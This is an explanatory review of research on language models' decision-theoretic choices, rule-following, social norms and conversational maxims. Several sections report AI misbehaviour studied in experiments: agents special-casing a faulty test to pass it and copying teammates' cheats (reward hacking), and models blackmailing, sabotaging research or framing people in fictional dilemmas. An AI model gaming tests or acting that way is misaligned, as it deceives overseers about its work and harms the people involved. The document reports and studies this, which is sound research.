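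DeepSeek and Grok 4 both calculated expected values of about 990 dollars for one box and 1,010 for two. DeepSeek followed the calculation, but Grok took one box anyway. The surveyor considered Grok's answer more principled. That seems wrong if "principled" means following a decision theory, because CDT, EDT and FDT all favour two boxes with those numbers. Grok's answer fits a simpler rule, "always one-box". Claude's answer is easier to defend. It reasoned that it would get 1,001 dollars instead of 1,000 by taking one box, which is correct if the predictor never errs.

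The surveyor also presented the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the others all chose to smoke, most with high confidence. One-boxing and smoking together match FDT, as the surveyor tentatively concluded, but they match EDT with the tickle defence equally well. Both surveys were small, with little or no repetition. The smoking question also followed the others in the same conversations, so earlier answers could have influenced the responses to it.

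The models may also be repeating text from their training data. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum that has discussed the subject at length, 63% favoured one box and 7% two. Philosophers' opinions alone would not explain the result, since 39% of those in a 2020 survey favoured two boxes and 31% one. Among specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured two boxes and 20% one. GPT-4o and Qwen3 called the predictor "Omega", the name used on LessWrong, although the question hadn't mentioned it, which suggests that text from the forum shaped their answers. The models may also find the arguments for one-boxing better, or people who rated answers during training may have preferred it.

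Testing models on new problems with the same structure would help to separate a learned opinion from a general way of reasoning. There are a few hints that the opinion doesn't fully carry over to such problems. The 2025 post mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy less readily than they one-boxed, although EDT and FDT treat the two problems alike. In DTBench, Opus 4.7 picked the equivalent of not smoking on a question that resembled the smoking lesion but told a different story. A single question can't establish much, but this is the kind of mismatch to expect if models have learned the accepted answer to a famous puzzle better than the reasoning behind it.

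### Playing against a copy

Predictors like Newcomb's are rare, but many AI agents already run on the same few models and may negotiate with one another. The twin prisoner's dilemma represents this situation. Two copies of one model choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each tries to maximise its own points:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
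| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so a follower of CDT defects. If the copy makes the same choice with probability q, the evidential value of cooperating is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and that of defecting is 2 × (1 − q). Cooperating has the higher evidential value if q is above 75%.

Copies of a language model don't necessarily make the same choice, because each run samples its own tokens. If a model knows that it cooperates in exactly half of all runs, then cooperating in one run leaves the chance that its copy cooperates at 50%. Its choice is evidence about the copy's choice only if it is unsure of its own tendencies. For example, if it thinks it is equally likely to be a model that cooperates in 95% of runs or one that cooperates in 5%, then after cooperating it should put the chance that the copy cooperates at 90.5%, and EDT then favours cooperation.

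*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which Cuhel, Za and Panos presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models cooperate with copies because the copies are versions of themselves or because their choices will probably match. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, cooperation depended on the expected correlation, not on whether the other player was a copy. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. EDT implies this result, since under EDT only the evidence matters, and the result counts against the idea that models favour their own kind.

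In the same experiments, an identical instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. One possible reason is that the word doesn't identify a principle. In most introductions to game theory, the rational choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is to defect, while on an evidential view it is rational to cooperate with a close enough copy. So the instruction doesn't test whether a model can apply CDT or EDT on request. To test that, a researcher would have to name the theory in the prompt and check whether the model's choices change at the right thresholds.

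*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the correlation by telling nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at a stated similarity of 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, as a follower of CDT would, and often wrote that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity rose further, which is hard to reconcile with either theory.

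Each of the six models began to cooperate every time at a score between 60% and 80%. The threshold for cooperating under EDT depends on what a score means. If 70% means that the other player copies the model's choice with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise does the opposite, the threshold is the 75% derived above. In their written reasoning, most models that treated the score as a probability of copying assumed instead that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2q − 1 and defecting 0, so the threshold falls to 50%, the same figure that Kundu and colleagues derive for their game. Scores came in steps of ten, so a follower of EDT would cooperate every time from 80% under the first reading and from 60% under the second, which roughly matches the observed range.

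Concern for the other player doesn't explain the pattern well, because a model that added both players' points together would cooperate regardless of similarity. Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the players' written reasoning. In its classifications, the players nearly always cited their own payoff and seldom the common good. As similarity rose, they more often mentioned that both players reason alike, in up to 96% of answers.

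However, the source of the score had little effect on the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues told five models that it measured agreement on various tests, from moral dilemmas to personality questionnaires, and the choice of test made hardly any difference. In two control conditions, the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, so it held no information about the other player, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when it was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. Three models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

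EDT doesn't justify this, because a meaningless score is not evidence about anybody's choice. These models respond correctly to the size of the score but not to whether it is meaningful. A seller's agent could exploit that by showing a buyer's agent an invented similarity score.

These games also differ from unprompted action. The prompts lay out the payoffs and point out the similarity, so they almost suggest evidential reasoning, and the points have no use outside the game. A better test would be a longer task in which an agent discovers that its counterpart runs on the same model.

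Assuming that a model's successor will play the same way is also risky. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 38 games and found that cooperation differs between companies' models and between model generations. Short tests of each new model may partly solve this problem. Cuhel and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in a model's later choices (average R² of 0.51) from only five to ten trial scenarios.

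### Training a model towards causal decision theory

One source of such differences may be the games that models play in training. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two vendors decide whether to hold or slash their prices, and the prompt describes the other vendor as another instance of the same model reading the same sheet.

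For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, then made answers that scored above the group's average more probable. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, averaging (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47 points. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, averaging 24/15 = 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more probable, as it would for any mixture of choices. The model ends up with a lower score, since 16 cooperators would earn one point each and 16 defectors would earn nothing.

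This scoring compares an answer with alternatives while holding the other players' choices fixed, as CDT does. After 70 training steps, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way.

Training on choices can thus change which theory a model endorses in the abstract. The model reasoned in writing before each choice, so training reinforced any arguments for defection along with the choices themselves. The model could have reused those arguments when asked about decision theory, which makes the change less surprising. Training on choices without written reasoning would show whether the choices alone are enough to change the model's view.

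The researchers chose a setting that would produce the effect easily, and they don't expect companies to train models on actual twin prisoner's dilemmas. Similar pressure could arise when copies of a model compete in other kinds of training, but it would probably be weaker, and its size is unknown.

After training, Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most of the forum that cooperation is rational.

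## Following rules stated in the prompt

Companies that deploy a model usually tell it what to do in a system prompt, which may contain dozens of rules, rather than letting it choose freely between boxes or gambles. A model that complies with a rule in every recorded answer may still not be following it, because the model might have answered the same way without the rule, or might also apply the rule to cases it doesn't cover.

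### The parts of following a rule

Suppose an online pharmacy instructs its assistant, in the system prompt, to end every answer about medicines with a note advising the user to check with a pharmacist. The model has to recognise when the rule applies, carry it out correctly, keep to it over a long conversation, leave its other behaviour unchanged, and resolve conflicts with other instructions, and it can do some of these but fail at others.

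| The user's request | What the rule requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is grapefruit juice safe with statins? | A note | The model treats this as a question about food |
| Which drawing tablet should I buy? | No note | The word "tablet" triggers a note |
| What is the highest daily dose of ibuprofen? | A final note that mentions a pharmacist | The note comes first, or mentions a doctor |
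| The same question, after 30 messages about travel | A note | The model has stopped adding notes |
| What should I pack for Norway? | The answer the model would have given anyway | The whole answer becomes more cautious |
| The ibuprofen question, with a request to leave out warnings | Depends on which instruction has priority | The choice depends on how the user words the request |

*SoFA* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 55 rules that each required a particular sentence under some condition, such as when the user asks for nutrition advice. A model passed a rule only if it included the sentence when answering a related question and left it out when answering an unrelated one, such as a question about photosynthesis. Without the unrelated question, a model could pass by adding the sentence to every answer. About half of the related questions also pushed the model to break the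 rule. No model passed more than 40% of the rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the questions that pushed it to break the rule but worse on the unrelated ones, and its overall pass rate was lower.

### Programs as judges, and two kinds of error

Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, created RULES, a set of 14 text scenarios that test whether models follow rules. Nine of the 19 rules forbid something, such as revealing a secret key, and the other ten require something, such as giving a particular reply. A few lines of code check each answer by comparing strings of characters, so scoring is repeatable and needs no human judge. The comparison is very literal. If the password is "Open Sesame" and a model writes "open sesame", the code counts the secret as kept.

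GPT-4 had a nearly perfect score, while open models did poorly, especially on rules that required them to do something. One likely reason is that a model can keep a secret by giving almost any answer, even an irrelevant one, whereas very few answers satisfy a requirement. Scores on prohibitions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

*Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RuleBench, a benchmark that uses rules of the form "if this, then that". The prompt contains the one rule that fits the question, sometimes among as many as 30 that don't. A triggering error is picking the wrong rule, and an execution error is picking the right one but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In the pharmacy example, missing the statin question would be a triggering error, and recommending a doctor would be an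 execution error. Triggering errors were common when the condition was complicated, such as a long chain of family relationships, and execution errors when the condition was simple but the conclusion was odd.

Sun and colleagues rewrote some rules so that they led to a false answer, to test whether models were using the rules or recalling what they already knew. In one task, the models sorted harmful texts into six categories. Given a single correct rule, GPT-4o gave the answer the rule required 99.7% of the time, but with a rewritten rule it did so only 8.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the required answer nearly 100% of the time with both. GPT-4o's almost perfect compliance with the correct rules is therefore weak evidence that it was using them.

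### Would the model have done it anyway?

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, deals with the same problem by comparing rules with models' defaults. The researchers gave 12 models 60 programming jobs with 25 to 35 rules each. To find these defaults, they also ran nine models on tasks with a rule removed. A rule counted as going against the default if at least five of the nine models acted contrary to it. For rules without enough of this evidence, the researchers relied on earlier labels.

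Claude Opus 4.7 did best, satisfying 85.9% of applicable rules overall and 78.6% of those that went against the default. All 12 models scored lower on rules against the default than they did overall, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The overall score includes the rules against the default, which made up just over half of the total, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points.

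The stricter score probably still includes some accidental compliance, since up to four of the nine models might have obeyed a rule that counted as going against the default without being told to. A cleaner measure would be a model's compliance rate with the rule in the prompt minus its rate without it. Most verdicts also depended on another model's judgement, and when Huang and colleagues changed the judge for a small sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of verdicts. But the gap was larger, at 13.1 points, for rules that a program could check, so the direction of the gap seems reliable.

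Omissions, such as skipping a required check, made up 77% of the failures, mainly because most of the rules required something. Agents failed 23.8% of those rules and 20.8% of the rules that forbade or limited something, so the large difference between the two kinds of rule in RULES has mostly disappeared, at least in this kind of work.

### Several rules at once

Models perform much worse when a single answer must satisfy every rule. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed one to three formatting rules in conversations with four to ten user messages, such as using each of several keywords a set number of times. A program checked the final answer. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those in which a strong model satisfied every rule in at least one of eight attempts.

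Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, satisfying every rule in 48.4% of tasks, while the average for 14 models was 25.1%. Stronger models have appeared since. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. On a second set of tasks, with rules about things like tone and audience, Claude Opus 4.6 came first. Another model judged those answers, and changing the judge moved scores by 5 to 9 points but had little effect on the ranking.

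With three rules, most models passed about a third as often as with one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in satisfying several rules at once. However, pass rates could fall this much even if the rules didn't interfere with each other. A model that satisfies each rule 41% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all three only 7% of the time, which is below the 14% or so that a drop to a third would give. Models may do better than independence predicts because the filter removed the hardest combinations. The individual rules were also difficult, and models satisfied only 37.5% of them on average.

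Models broke rules given early in the conversation no more often than recent ones, and conversation length had no detectable effect. But ten messages is a fairly short conversation, and Xu and colleagues cite *SEQUOR* (2026), in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns.

Conflicts between rules need a separate test, because the correct answer depends on whose instruction has priority. In a pilot experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put contradictory instructions in two places, then swapped them. System prompts, project files and user messages tied for the highest priority, followed by descriptions of tools and then of reusable skills. The experiment used only four pairs of instructions, and three of the nine models didn't show this exact order. If there is a tie, the pharmacy can't count on the model to follow its rule when a user asks for no warnings.

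Businesses with their own written policies need more than a general score. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) proposes a profile that separately measures how many obligations a system meets, whether it still follows a rule after the rule is rephrased, and whether it refuses too much. Performance can also depend on the kind of content a rule covers. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark of system-prompt rules for models that process images, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 37.8 and 47.3 in all five categories, while nearly all the other models were much weaker on rules about visual content than on the rest.

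### Telling a model that something doesn't matter

Some instructions require a model to keep one factor from affecting another. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied this with simulated users, which researchers and companies use in place of survey respondents. The prompt described a user who either liked or avoided risk, and the model chose that user a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. If the prompt doesn't mention colour, a model may reasonably guess that bold people like bold colours. Ren and colleagues examined what happens when the prompt states that the user has no colour preference.

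Such a user can choose one colour more often than the other, as long as the user's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. If a model picks tangerine for 70% of risk-takers and 40% of cautious users, the difference is 30 percentage points. The researchers counted any difference above 15 points as a shift.

Researchers tested five open models on 477 constructed cases. When the prompt stated a definite colour preference, at most 3.6% of cases shifted. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% of cases shifted, depending on the model. On 160 newly written questions, the range was 51% to 81%. The shifts nearly always went in the same direction as when the prompt didn't mention the second preference. Yet when asked which preference the prompt described, the models usually answered correctly.

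In a second experiment, the user was choosing between a volatile investment fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the user didn't care about colour and that the brochure colours had been assigned at random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-taking users chose it 95 percentage points more often than cautious users did. With the brochure colours swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. One could defend a single choice of tangerine because a user with no colour preference wouldn't mind, but an expected-utility maximiser with no such preference would not use brochure colour to choose between funds that differ in risk. Three of the five models showed large effects of this kind, and the other two showed almost none.

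Ren and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A network draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention from the options and the question to the description of the user's attitude to risk, which reduced the colour shift by 72% to 88%. But this also almost eliminated the effect of that attitude on choices about risk, where it was supposed to matter. Stating a colour preference worked by giving one colour such a high score that attitude to risk could no longer change the choice. A model can therefore follow "this user likes muted colours" without being able to ignore irrelevant information, as "this user doesn't care about colour" requires.

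### Norms that nobody states

People learn many norms by watching who gets ignored or excluded. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) define normative competence as the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. They used arbitrary norms, such as including a check mark or writing "drendal" instead of "and", so that models could not rely on norms in their training data.

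Three agents discussed difficult exam questions. Two of them, running on GPT-5 Nano, knew the norm and always followed it. The third, a newcomer running on a small Gemma 3 model, did not know it. If the newcomer's message satisfied the norm, the other two shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

The newcomer did not learn the norm from a memory of the last ten discussions, even when it was a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's message before sending it. In the simplest version, a model edited the message to resemble the established agents' messages. Other versions first described the norm in words, compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or reasoned about what the other agents expected. The rates below are averages across these designs and three models.

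| Type of norm | Example | How often the newcomer followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Use a word at least a given number of times | "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Results varied widely with the editing model. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, and the two smaller models averaged about 35%. Small differences in wording could also matter. When the norm required messages to begin with an invented word, one design with Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time if the word was "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time if it was "zorbax". A system that had learned the general form of the norm should have done about equally well on both.

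Next, the researchers gave individual agents habits that the group didn't enforce. The components that learned the real norm best also copied the most habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the component's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying everything can be sensible when exclusion is harmful and an extra star has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet, so a newcomer that kept copying would run out of words before it answered the question. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The experiment used fairly small models, so the strongest current ones may be more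 selective.

### A rule against cheating and a teammate who cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put a written rule in every agent's instructions and then showed some agents a teammate breaking it. Those agents had only the teammate's behaviour to learn from. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions included "Do not special-case test inputs" and a direction to write ABORT and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

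The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw besides the rule | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| That statement and a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

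Vaid compares this with research on descriptive norms, which are people's impressions of what others do and get away with. People break a rule more readily after seeing someone else break it with approval. The labels strongly affected the agents too, and some cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. But approval can't explain why a third of agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid's other explanation is that the record showed agents a method that worked, since every honest program had failed the faulty test and the cheat had passed it.

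Agents cheated less when an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test and stated the rule. Even with this warning, 82% cheated if the system had marked another teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if that cheat had no label.

Vaid found the same contagion in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

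The accepted cheat had much less influence once it was no longer in the text. Agents that had seen one and then received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

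### Norms from training

Developers can instead train a norm into the model's weights, where it affects every conversation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

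| Additional training | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The training on advice is the most striking because it used only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas, and least resembled the test. Its examples showed the assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma, while the test required the assistant to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test results but didn't reduce misconduct on other audits.

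Kutasov and colleagues produced the examples with explanations by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to work within society's rules and norms. They recorded the model's answers and deleted the instructions before training on them. After this training, the model no longer needed the prompt to follow the norm.

Kutasov and colleagues take their results to mean that a model should learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. That fits the data, but the training sets differed in more than their explanations. A model rewrote each response in the advice set to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, misconduct rose to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

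Good behaviour in training also doesn't show which norm the model has learned. Suppose a developer trains the pharmacy's assistant on thousands of answers that end with the safety note. The examples fit "follow the pharmacy's policy", "protect users from harm" and "always mention a pharmacist", but these norms lead to different behaviour if the pharmacy drops its policy. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning. The difference came from documents used earlier in training about how the model was meant to behave.

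A prompted rule is easier to study than a trained one because researchers can delete a line from a prompt more cleanly than they can remove a single norm from a trained network. Trained norms can also depend on the character the model is playing. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

### Obeying a norm or maximising a reward for obedience

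A model could add the pharmacy's note because it follows the rule, or because it maximises a utility function that rewards adding it. Suppose one assistant follows the rule, a second maximises a score that drops by 10 points whenever an answer about medicines lacks the note, and a third maximises a score that rises by one point for every note in such an answer. All three add the note when asked about ibuprofen, but they can behave differently in unusual situations.

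| Situation | Follows the rule | Loses 10 points per missing note | Gains 1 point per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can steer the conversation towards medicines | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Does so |
| Leaving out a note would bring some other benefit worth 20 points | Adds the note | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Leaving out one note would prevent five omissions by other copies | Adds the note | Leaves it out, if those omissions also count | Leaves it out, if those notes also count |

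The two assistants also differ when they are unsure whether a question is about a medicine. If the second assistant loses one point for an unnecessary note, the decision-threshold formula says it should add a note whenever the chance that the question is about a medicine exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. It would then add notes to many answers that have nothing to do with medicines. The first assistant's rule doesn't require it to lower its standard this way.

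Behaviour can therefore rule out particular utility functions, but not all of them, because the researcher can always raise the penalty to 1,000 points and count only the assistant's own omissions in the current conversation. An assistant with that utility function would add the note in every row of the table. It would still omit the note for a benefit above 1,000 points, whereas an assistant that treats the rule as absolute never would. But an experiment can offer only finite benefits, so it can show that the penalty is at least a certain size and cannot show that the assistant would follow the rule whatever the benefit.

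Vaid's results rule out some simple descriptions of GPT-5.6 Luna. A strict rule-follower would never have cheated. An agent that cared only about acceptance, and could write the cheat, would have used it almost every time once it knew that passing code was accepted. Only 44% of agents did so. Such an agent would also have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports could have come from an agent that strictly obeys the rule, one that gives cheating a large penalty, or one that cheats only rarely. An agent that cheats 3% of the time would produce 84 honest reports in a row about once in 13 attempts. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by making acceptance worth more, for example by letting an accepted program release money for a cause the model favours, and checking whether the reports stay honest.

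## The norms of conversation

The pharmacy's assistant also follows some norms that nobody wrote into its prompt. When a user asks about grapefruit juice and statins, it stays on that question and stops after a reasonable length. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the best-known account of such norms. Keith Frankish argues in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) that a chatbot's only desire is to play a game whose rules are these norms.

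### Grice's maxims

Grice observed that conversations are usually cooperative. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and he spelled this out in four groups of maxims. In one of his examples, a driver remarks, "I'm low on gas", and a passer-by replies, "There is a station around the corner on Main St." If that is true and the station is open, the reply follows all the maxims.

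| Maxim | What it requires | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the purpose requires, and no more | "There is a station somewhere in this county." |
| Quality | Only what the speaker believes and has evidence for | "There is a station around the corner", from someone who has never been to the town |
| Relation | Relevance | "My brother drives a lorry." |
| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | "Fuel is obtainable where Main Street, having turned, ceases to be visible." |

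The original reply doesn't say that the station is open. The driver infers it because the remark would otherwise be useless. Grice called something inferred this way a conversational implicature. Speakers can also create an implicature by openly breaking a maxim, which Grice called flouting. If someone asks a critic whether a restaurant is good and the critic answers, "The chairs are comfortable", the listener concludes that the food is bad.

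The maxims are a set of norms, and they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either give less information than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence. A chatbot faces this conflict whenever a user asks for a fact it is unsure of. The models that answered almost every exam question, however large the penalty for errors, behaved as if the maxim of quantity took priority over the maxim of quality.

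### Do models keep the maxims?

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries and posed them to three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A language model then judged whether each reply followed each conversational maxim. The replies mostly followed the maxim of quality but tended to be too long, and Gemma 3 12B did best overall.

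These results are less informative than the size of the sample suggests. "Quality" here meant that a reply seemed genuine and reliable, whereas Grice's maxim is about whether it is true. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the three models tested. Two people checked 150 of its verdicts on each maxim and agreed with 94% and 92% of those on quality, but only 51% and 73% of those on relation.

Another experiment also gives reason to distrust such judges. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), people and a language model judged whether utterances broke assumptions based on the maxims. People most often found no violation, while the model almost always found one.

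VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, relied more on whether the conversation achieved its purpose. In their text simulation, language models played three "directors", who each knew how one side of a small block structure should look, and a "builder", who had to assemble it from their instructions. When a builder worked alone, could see every side and received suggestions of legal moves, the share of correctly placed blocks rose by about 63 percentage points in 20 turns. When the builder and directors had to talk, the gain fell to between 10 and 16 points, even though all of them could see every side. When each director saw only its own side and the builder was GPT-4.1 mini, the gain was 6 to 8 points.

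The researchers also tried telling the builder to take messages literally, or to consider how well each message followed the maxims. In half of the runs, the builder had a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1 mini directs, with tool | GPT-4.1 mini directs, no tool | GPT-5.4 mini directs, with tool | GPT-5.4 mini directs, no tool |
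|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Take messages literally | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Consider the maxims | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

The only statistically significant effect of either prompt was the rise from 5.8 to 8.7, and it was right at the usual 5% threshold. With eight such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a third of the time. The same prompt had no useful effect without the tool. These results therefore give little evidence that including the maxims in a prompt makes a model a better listener.

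VanderHoeven and colleagues also predicted that breaking different maxims would cause different failures. False or irrelevant instructions should leave the builder with no valid move, while padded or ambiguous ones should lead to moves that are legal but wrong. The results partly fit. Builders succeeded more often when directors described colour, size and layer accurately, and failed more often when they followed irrelevant instructions. Giving two instructions at once made almost no difference. (The researchers call all of these breaches "flouting", but they attribute no intention to the models, and nothing suggests that the directors were hinting at anything, as Grice's critic was.)

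The irrelevant instructions bear on the response test. Under the maxim of relation, a director should have stopped asking for changes to its side once that side was complete, but some directors kept asking. This may be partly because the simulation called for an instruction, but they could have written "my side is finished", which would have been relevant.

The same study includes a training experiment that helps to separate conforming to the maxims from being guided by them. The researchers took 6,201 pairs of instructions and trained open models to prefer the instruction in each pair that a builder had acted on. The trained directors described the blocks more accurately than untrained ones, although nobody had trained them on the maxims themselves. A model's messages can thus come to fit the maxims because such messages are effective in the task.

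A researcher can also describe conversational norms with a utility function. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits models' replies with a theory of polite speech in which the speaker balances being informative against making the listener feel good. In a much simplified version, a reply has the value

φ × (informational value) + (1 − φ) × (social value)

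Suppose a friend has baked a bad cake. "It was dry" has an informational value of 1 and a social value of 0, and "It was nice" has values of 0.4 and 0.8. The honest reply scores higher if φ is above 0.57. A fitted φ summarises how a model resolves such conflicts as if it weighed the two values, but the model may not actually weigh them.

All of these experiments measure conformity to the maxims or its effects. A researcher could test more directly whether the maxims guide the model by changing only what the listener already knows and checking whether the model leaves out exactly the information that has become redundant.

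### Frankish's chat game

Frankish's argument uses the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, a system really has those beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour well and no simpler method would. Frankish adopts this view because it is generous to chatbots. His argument then has four premises:

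1. The intentional stance is the only practicable way to predict a chatbot's particular replies, so chatbots have beliefs.
2. Beliefs don't lead to action without a desire, so a chatbot must also have at least one desire.
3. A chatbot has no needs that informing, advising or warning people would serve, so there are no grounds for attributing a desire to do those things.
4. We should attribute no more desires than prediction requires, and a single desire, to play the chat game, is enough.

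The chat game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by human standards. Its rules are roughly Grice's maxims, and the prompt can modify them. A request for a story relaxes the maxim of quality, and a request for verse changes the maxim of manner. Frankish compares chatbots to a chess program, whose moves we predict by assuming that it wants to play chess, although it gets no enjoyment from the game. In his view, a chatbot that tells someone to see a doctor is making a move in the chat game, not giving advice.

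In support of the first premise, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. He then asked where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go to visit the town where Balzac was married. Anyone who attributed the belief about Berdychiv to the chatbot could have predicted the gist of its answers. But in another trial it replied that Balzac was married in Paris, so attributing the belief was less useful for predicting answers across conversations than within one. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number per case predicts many of a capable model's answers supports this premise more strongly.

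The second premise is harder to assess than it looks. Frankish considers predicting replies from the chatbot's design, but objects that we can't predict which reply it will give just from knowing it was trained to converse. That is true, but we can't predict this from the desire to play the chat game either. All the detail in the prediction comes from the beliefs. The desire adds only that the chatbot will reply cooperatively, which we already had reason to expect from its training.

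The third premise seems weakest to me. Frankish traces human desires to our needs as social creatures that must survive and reproduce. A chess program has no such needs, yet he credits it with a desire to play chess because this makes sense of its moves. If a system can have a desire without a need, a model trained to inform people could have a desire to inform them. So a model's lack of needs can't rule out communicative desires, and the argument has to rest on economy.

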